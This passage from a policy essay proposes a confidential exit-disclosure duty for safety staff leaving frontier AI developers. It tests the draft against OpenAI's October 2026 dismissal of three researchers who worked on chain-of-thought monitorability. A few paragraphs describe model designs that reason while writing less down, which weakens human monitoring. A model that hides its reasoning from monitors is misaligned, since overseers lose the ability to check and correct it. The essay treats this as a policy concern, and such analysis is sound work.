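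A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was misleading, and ruled that Brown could face trial over it. But the SEC dropped the whole case on 20 November 2025 and can't bring it again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC calls this an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and he kept his job.

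Surveys found a lot of anxiety about personal liability but less evidence that it deters people. BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) covers 400 people who make security decisions at British and American companies. Stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had given 70% a worse opinion of the job, but only 15% thought the trend would deter people from taking it. About 41% said their boards now took security more seriously, though only 10% said this had brought more money.

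In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78% of 650 security chiefs were concerned about their own liability, up from 56% a year earlier. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) dates the interviews to July and August 2025, before the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case but a year after the judge had dismissed most of it, so the case alone seems unlikely to explain the increase. BlackFog and Splunk both sell security products, and neither company's survey checked whether anyone had turned down a job.

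In a survey by the cloud company Fastly, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Liability Risks Spur Policy Changes at 93% of Organizations*, 41% of organisations responded to the liability risk by giving their security chief a larger part in board-level decisions. Some also changed their disclosure policies. Fastly's Marshall Erwin warned in Fortune (2025) that accountability should lead to better security and "not just modify disclosure documents". An AI developer could make the same mistake by spending more on the lawyers who review exit filings than on the tests that leavers complain about.

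These findings apply only partly to exit disclosure. Security chiefs feared punishment for their own conduct, whereas the draft protections for leavers would shield a safety researcher who makes an honest statement. Brown's presentation is a closer parallel, because an exit duty would also send a company's frank internal documents to a regulator.

### Whether people stop writing things down

A manager who knows that a message may end up in an exit filing can cancel a test by phone instead. In 1993, when Congress was considering making the US Federal Reserve publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, similarly expected members to stop testing new ideas in front of each other. The Fed decided to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

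Economists disagree about how publishing transcripts affected debate at the Fed. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew the public would read their words. A later analysis published by LSE (2017) concluded that publication had not hurt the committee's deliberations. Exit filings would stay confidential and quote only a few documents, so they should have less effect on debate than full transcripts. But a promise of confidentiality may not reassure every manager at an AI company, just as the five-year delay before publication may not have reassured everyone at the Fed.

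A company that stops keeping records also weakens its own defence. If the head of cyber testing has a dated note about the shortened test and the company has nothing in writing, the company can't show that an outside firm had already done part of the work. A legislature could strengthen the incentive to keep records by requiring a short written reason whenever a developer shortens or skips a planned safety test. If the reason were missing, the regulator would have grounds to inspect.

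Interviews can recover some of what people leave out of documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses outside checks on whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. It lists self-censorship by employees as a risk, but also cites research suggesting that staff may tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management.

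Employees might hold back concerns too. A researcher who spots a weak safeguard in April could wait to object until she leaves in September, when the company can no longer dismiss her for it. By then the company may have released the model. This is probably uncommon, since most of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied spoke up while still employed. The form should ask when the person first noticed the problem and whom they told. The regulator should still accept a late objection, because the person may have had good reason to fear speaking earlier.

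The duty could also make managers listen to staff sooner. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public pressure on AI companies works partly because they fear losing staff who conclude that the company is behaving badly. Exit filings would add to that fear. Suppose lengthening a test would cost $1 million, and ignoring the researcher who asks for it would raise the chance of an adverse filing from 5% to 30%. If a filing costs the company $5 million, ignoring her costs an expected $1.25 million, so the company should lengthen the test. If a filing costs $3 million, ignoring her costs an expected $750,000, and a company that cares only about money will do so.

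The cost that discourages hiring also gives staff their leverage, so a legislature can't remove that cost without weakening their leverage. But it can make the cost depend on how the company treated the objection. The regulator could prioritise inspections where nobody had answered the objection, and usually ask only for documents where a senior manager had replied in writing with reasons. If an answered objection cost the company $500,000 instead of $5 million, the expected cost per hire in the original example would fall to $20,000 for a company that always answered. Some companies would send polite replies and change nothing, so an official would need to read the reasons.

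Leverage can also help someone with a weak case. An employee who wants a promotion could hint that she will write a hostile statement if she doesn't get it.

### When either side shades its account

Both the company and the departing employee have reasons to write a misleading account. A company can describe a dissenter as a rule-breaker, as former Wells Fargo employees alleged the bank had done. There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. A departing employee can present a quarrel over pay as one over safety. The table gives a sign of each tactic and a way to counter it.

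| Possible distortion | Sign worth checking | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The company presents dissent as misconduct | The investigation began after the objection, and colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs | The company gives the date the investigation began and says how it treated similar breaches |
| The company presents dissent as poor performance | Ratings dropped suddenly after the objection | The company attaches the last three ratings and bonuses, with their original dates |
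| The company presents a dismissal as restructuring | Someone else is soon doing the same work | The company reports after six months who does the work now |
| The leaver presents a grievance over pay or a manager as a safety concern | The first mention of safety came after a refused promotion | The leaver lists any objections made before the departure, with dates |
| The leaver times the statement around a share sale or stock-market listing | The leaver knew of the problem for months and wrote just after selling shares, or just before the listing during settlement talks | A fixed deadline, and disclosure of shares held and recently sold |
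| The leaver is helping a new employer | The statement criticises practices that the new employer shares | The leaver names the new employer and any rival offers |
| The leaver is promoting a campaign | The statement repeats the campaign's demands and names no event | The form accepts only claims about specific events, and asks about paid advocacy work |

Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. For example, an employee who is denied a promotion may speak frankly about safety because they no longer have a career at the company to protect.

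Some invented numbers show how reliable the signs might be. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people for misconduct after they raised safety objections, and 30 of the dismissals are pretexts. If the investigation began after the objection in 80% of the pretexts and 30% of the genuine cases, a regulator would see this sign in 24 pretexts and 21 genuine cases. A dismissal with the sign would have a 53% chance of being a pretext.

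Now suppose 100 leavers report safety objections, and 20 of them are really complaining about something else. If 70% of those 20 and 25% of the sincere 80 had put nothing in writing before they left, the regulator would receive 34 reports with no earlier written objection, of which 14 would be disguised grievances and 20 would be sincere. Most people with no earlier record would still be telling the truth. In both examples, the sign justifies asking for documents but is far from proof.

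Jan Leike's departure shows why having an interest should not disqualify a witness. After criticising OpenAI, he joined its competitor Anthropic, as Nolan notes. Anthropic may have benefited from the criticism, but an inspector could still check his complaint about computing power against OpenAI's records. A rival can also have an interest in defending a leaver. When a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines left for OpenAI in January 2026, unnamed sources claimed that the startup had fired him for "unethical reasons". Fortune (2026) quotes a message sent in response, which said, "We do not share these concerns." The dispute was not about safety, but a regulator could also receive conflicting accounts from two competitors.

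Leavers who hold company shares can have a reason to stay silent or delay. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a damaging statement reduced their value by 5%, so they might wait until after the next share sale. Their statement could still be true, but they could face questions about selling to a buyer who didn't know of the problem. Paid notice can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind reportedly keeps some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while still paying them, and someone living on that salary may not want to criticise the company. This is another reason to start the filing deadline when the covered work stops.

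The company's signatories should disclose their interests as well. They should state on the form whether the manager who ended someone's employment was the subject of that person's objection, or stood to receive a bonus if the model was released on time. A regulator can keep these answers confidential, since it needs them only to judge the accounts.

Penalties should apply to both sides, but only for claims the writer knew were false, so that a researcher who misjudges a test result or a manager who misremembers a meeting isn't punished. If the regulator is a US federal agency, knowingly lying to it about something important is already a crime. For most cases a fine would be better, because the threat of prison could silence honest leavers who can't afford a lawyer. Fines should be larger for companies, since a $50,000 penalty might deter a former employee but would hardly deter a company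 trying to protect a major release.

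## A complete duty applied to the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The table illustrates one of many ways a legislature could combine the design choices discussed so far. The penalty figures were created for the draft and do not come from any existing law.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Covered roles | About 12 named posts at each frontier developer, plus everyone, including contractors, who assesses or manages serious model risks. The developer sends the regulator a register of names each quarter. |
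| Triggers | The person stops the covered work, receives notice or loses system access, whichever comes first. A team that loses half its staff within 12 months needs a separate filing. |
| Company filing | For every exit: the date, who proposed it, who took over, and yes-or-no answers on objections to releases, shortened tests, missing computing power and settlements. For a named post, dismissal, investigation or recorded safety objection, also: the reason, with the policy, act and date; when any investigation began; how the company treated similar cases; and how it answered the person's concerns. |
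| Leaver's statement | Compulsory for named posts and optional for others. The same yes-or-no answers, up to ten numbered claims about specific events, and the writer's financial interests. No contract can forbid it. |
| Company reply | Admits, denies or qualifies each claim and names the documents. An uninvolved non-executive director signs. |
| Deadlines, in business days | Telephone call about a dismissal: 1. Both sealed accounts: 10. Both replies: 30. Regulator's decision: 60. |
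| Recipient | A regulator that can demand documents and interview people. In California, this would be the attorney general. |
| Release | The company announces vacancies in named posts. The accounts stay confidential, and the regulator publishes only its own findings. A third exit from a named post within 12 months requires an inspection. |
| Penalties | For the company, 0.001% of yearly revenue for each day a filing is late and up to 1% for a knowingly false answer, with a $1 million minimum for false answers. For a leaver, up to $50,000 for a knowingly false claim. |

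### What happened at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal. The fullest account of their dismissal is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three cared about *monitorability*, the ability of humans to follow what a model is thinking. Many models write out intermediate steps as they work, and researchers can read them for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were co-authors.

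In the summer of 2026, AI company staff discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

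Korbak was meanwhile working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help, and Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

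On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company opened a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. The news was public that night, when *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Journal's first report.

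Each researcher reports being given a slightly different reason. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and later told the Journal that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni both say that OpenAI leaders cited the disappearing messages. KJZZ reports that Balesni was also told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. All three deny leaking.

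Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

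On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety and advisory committees. They said they had worked within the company's norms, and that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak blamed his dismissal on his warnings about monitorability, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", the Associated Press (2026) reported. He was later less certain, saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over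 Signal chats*.

OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also alleged a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It agreed with the researchers that the industry should preserve monitorability. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, which may explain the lack of detail.

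OpenAI had good reason to protect its model designs. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" inside the company but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had long complained that outsiders could obtain OpenAI's secrets too easily. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charges came after the dismissals and had no known connection with the three, but they show why the company takes insider threats seriously.

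In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted answers by 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators. It promised them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's September pledge.

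California sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the company's testing and safety claims, and its opening paragraphs do not mention the dismissals. None of the three researchers appears to have sued by late November, and no official body appears to have ruled on why they lost their jobs.

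### The case day by day

If the draft duty had been in force, the case would have followed this timetable. The dates assume a dismissal on Thursday 1 October and ignore public holidays.

| Deadline | Step under the draft | What happened in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 2 October | OpenAI telephones the regulator about all three dismissals | The press already had the story |
| Day 10, 15 October | OpenAI files an account of each exit, and each researcher may file a statement | The two sides had already argued in public on 8 and 9 October |
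| Day 15, 22 October | The regulator shows each side the other's account | The Journal published its reconstruction at about this time |
| Day 30, 12 November | Both sides reply | The lawmakers' deadline was one day later |
| Day 60, 24 December | The regulator tells both sides whether it will act, and why | No comparable decision was due |

The function test would almost certainly have covered Korbak, who was investigating a serious incident, and probably Balesni, who worked on monitoring. Whether it covered Wang would have depended on her duties, but the quarterly register would have settled that before any dispute arose.

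The timetable exposes a weakness in the draft. The researchers published their letter on day 5, so OpenAI could have read their main points before filing its sealed account. A legislature can't reasonably forbid public criticism to keep the exchange fair. The sealed accounts would still have mattered for anything the researchers had not published.

Second, firing three safety researchers in one afternoon would not have required an inspection, because the draft counts only exits from named posts. I would add a rule requiring one when a company dismisses three covered staff within 30 days. If a company dismisses 2.4 covered people a year on average, and the dismissals are independent, this should happen by chance only about once in 24 years.

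### What the forms would have contained

The table shows what OpenAI's filing on Korbak might have looked like. Entries marked "invented" are not claims about what either side did.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Type of exit | *Reported:* dismissal, at the company's initiative |
| Policy, act and date | *Reported:* he used Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. *Invented:* section 4 of the communications policy, on three dates in August |
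| Start of the investigation | *Reported:* within weeks of 1 September. *Invented:* 9 September |
| Similar cases | *Reported:* investigators also questioned other staff. *Invented:* nine people in all, of whom five had used disappearing messages |
| Safety concerns on file | *Reported by Korbak:* METR's limited access, and the loss of monitorability. *Invented:* messages of 4 and 18 August, with a manager's reply to the first |
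| Answers to the four closed questions | *Invented:* four times "no" |

The last row shows a weakness in the draft. Korbak's known concerns were about model designs and an outside investigation, so all four answers might have been truthful and still told the regulator nothing. His case would have received attention only because a dismissal requires the longer form.

In his statement, Korbak could have repeated three claims he has made in public: that talking to METR was his job, that nobody gave him a reason in writing, and that he had warned about monitorability for months. In a hypothetical reply, OpenAI might have admitted that it gave no written reason and that he had raised those warnings. It might also have agreed that talking to METR was his job, but added that it had told its METR team to use only Slack. The regulator would then have asked OpenAI for that instruction.

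The next table covers the main disputes in all three cases.

| Disputed point | Where a regulator could look | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI forbid Signal for this work? | The policy in force in August, instructions to the METR team, and whether managers used it too | Mostly settled |
| Did Balesni have permission to share his proposal? | The authorisation, and the version he sent | Permission settled. The content also, if a copy survives |
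| Did Wang try to give up access to the inbox? | IT requests, mailbox logs and her message to the executive | Settled |
| Did OpenAI punish similar conduct equally? | The investigation file on everyone it questioned | Mostly settled |
| Did any of the three reveal confidential information? | Surviving messages and interviews | Possibly never settled |
| Did their safety concerns influence the decision? | Emails between the people who decided | Disputed, unless someone wrote it down |

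Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may be unable to prove any leak they contained, and the researchers can't produce them to show there was none. The regulator could interview Greenblatt, who denies giving confidential information to The Information, but he could not easily prove his denial either.

The order of events is weaker evidence of a pretext than it might seem. Balesni and Korbak raised their concerns before the investigation began, but The Information's article appeared in between and gave OpenAI an independent reason to investigate.

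Comparing the dismissed staff with the other people OpenAI questioned would probably reveal more. If five people had used disappearing messages and OpenAI dismissed only the critics, it would have to explain what else the critics had done. If it had treated everyone with the same record alike, its account would look much stronger.

A confidential filing would also have removed one reason for OpenAI's silence, because the company could have described the alleged misconduct without publishing damaging claims about former staff. It would have been fairer to the three researchers too, since they could have answered a specific allegation instead of a public reference to a "breach of trust".

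Subpoenas do not guarantee full answers. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the dispute. An exit filing would at least give a regulator dates and document names to cite when it complains that an answer is incomplete.

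### Two other exits

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

The function test might not have covered her, because harm to children from sexual content is not a "critical safety incident" under California's definition. A list of named posts probably would have covered an executive at her level. OpenAI would then have had to report when it received the discrimination complaint, when it opened an investigation, and whether anyone who decided to dismiss her had also supported the product.

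Those dates would show whether the complaint could have been a response to her objection, but not whether the complaint was true. An AI safety regulator is not equipped to decide whether she discriminated against the colleague and should leave that to a court or employment agency. The regulator doesn't need his name to check the dates, so the filing should leave it out.

Most filings would be more routine. For example, a hypothetical evaluator resigns on Monday 2 November because a rival offers her 40% more pay. By 16 November, her employer sends a short record with her last working day, her successor's name and four "no" answers. Completing it might take fifteen minutes. She has no complaint, so she sends nothing. The regulator files the record without asking about her salary, and the public never hears about it.

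### How a regulator would enforce it

The simplest violation is not to file at all. To check for this, the regulator would compare the register of covered staff, the filings, and the payroll each quarter. If 27 people on the register had left the payroll in a year and the company had filed for 24, an official would ask about the other three. California employers already report each employee's wages to the state every quarter, so the regulator could use those reports if the law permitted it.

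A payroll check will not find people the company never put on the register or contractors paid through an agency. To help find them, an official could search public LinkedIn profiles for people who describe their work at a developer as safety testing or alignment, then ask why they are not on the register. Many will have exaggerated their role or forgotten to update their profile, so a mismatch should lead to a question and never directly to a fine.

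The regulator should also telephone a random sample of leavers who made no statement. Suppose 120 people leave five developers in a year, and 90 of them write nothing. If nine of the 90 had a serious unresolved objection, calling 30 of them would give the regulator a 98% chance of reaching at least one of the nine. That person might not speak openly, but random selection helps a little, because someone who talks to the regulator can truthfully say that it picked her name by chance.

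Penalties have to grow with the developer's revenue. The $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53 is about ten minutes' revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. If hiding a shortened test protects $30 million in profit and the regulator can prove three in ten false answers, the fine must exceed $100 million, or 0.2% of that developer's revenue, to make lying unprofitable on average. The draft's maximum of 1% allows larger fines for worse cases. At a developer with $100 million in revenue, 1% is $1 million, so a low-revenue company with a valuable launch might still find it worth lying.

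The company should face no penalty for an honest mistake that it corrects within 20 business days. Otherwise, staff who discover an error will have a reason to keep quiet about it.

The filings would accuse named people, including managers and outsiders such as Greenblatt, of misconduct. The regulator should tell each person the allegation and give them 15 business days to answer before it makes any finding about them. It should not share allegations with other employers, and should delete unproven ones after five years unless a case is still open. These rules would apply equally to a manager whom a leaver accuses of retaliation. The rules would not stop either side from making its case on social media, as both did in October.

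### Signs of failure after two years

The next table lists measures a regulator could publish after two years, assuming five developers and about 240 exits. The thresholds are judgements, and a legislature should set its own before the first filing.

| Measure | Value that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Covered exits that the company reported on time, according to the payroll check | Below 95% |
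| Dismissals for which the first filing names the policy, act and date | Below 80% |
| Filings with a safety objection on which the regulator decides by day 60 | Below 90% |
| Serious objections that the regulator first learned of from an exit filing | Fewer than 5 |
| Tests repeated, safeguards repaired or decisions reviewed because of a filing | None |
| Randomly called leavers who had a serious objection and had told no authority | Above 20% |
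| "No" answers that prove false in random checks | Above 10% |
| Written safety objections per covered employee, compared with the first six months | A fall of more than 30% that the regulator can't explain |
| Safety staff as a share of research staff | A fall of more than 20% |
| Confidential accounts that leak from the regulator | One or more |

The fourth measure is the hardest to fake. A company can improve its record on deadlines by hiring a diligent clerk, but the disclosures are only paperwork if the regulator learns nothing new from them. If one exit in ten involves a serious objection, and the regulator would otherwise have missed half of these, it should learn of about 12 objections in two years that it would otherwise have missed. The number would then fall below five by chance less than 1% of the time.

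Staff numbers and written objections need more caution as measures, because both can fall for innocent reasons. Korbak said former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns after the October dismissals, when no exit-disclosure duty was in force. A regulator would therefore need to survey covered staff before the duty began, or it could mistake existing fear for an effect of the law.

Two years is long enough to find out whether companies file, whether their answers are true and whether anyone acts on them, though not whether filings predict accidents. The legislature could let the duty expire after three years unless the regulator has published figures on these three questions. If the figures came out after two years, a year would remain to fix the form or abandon it.
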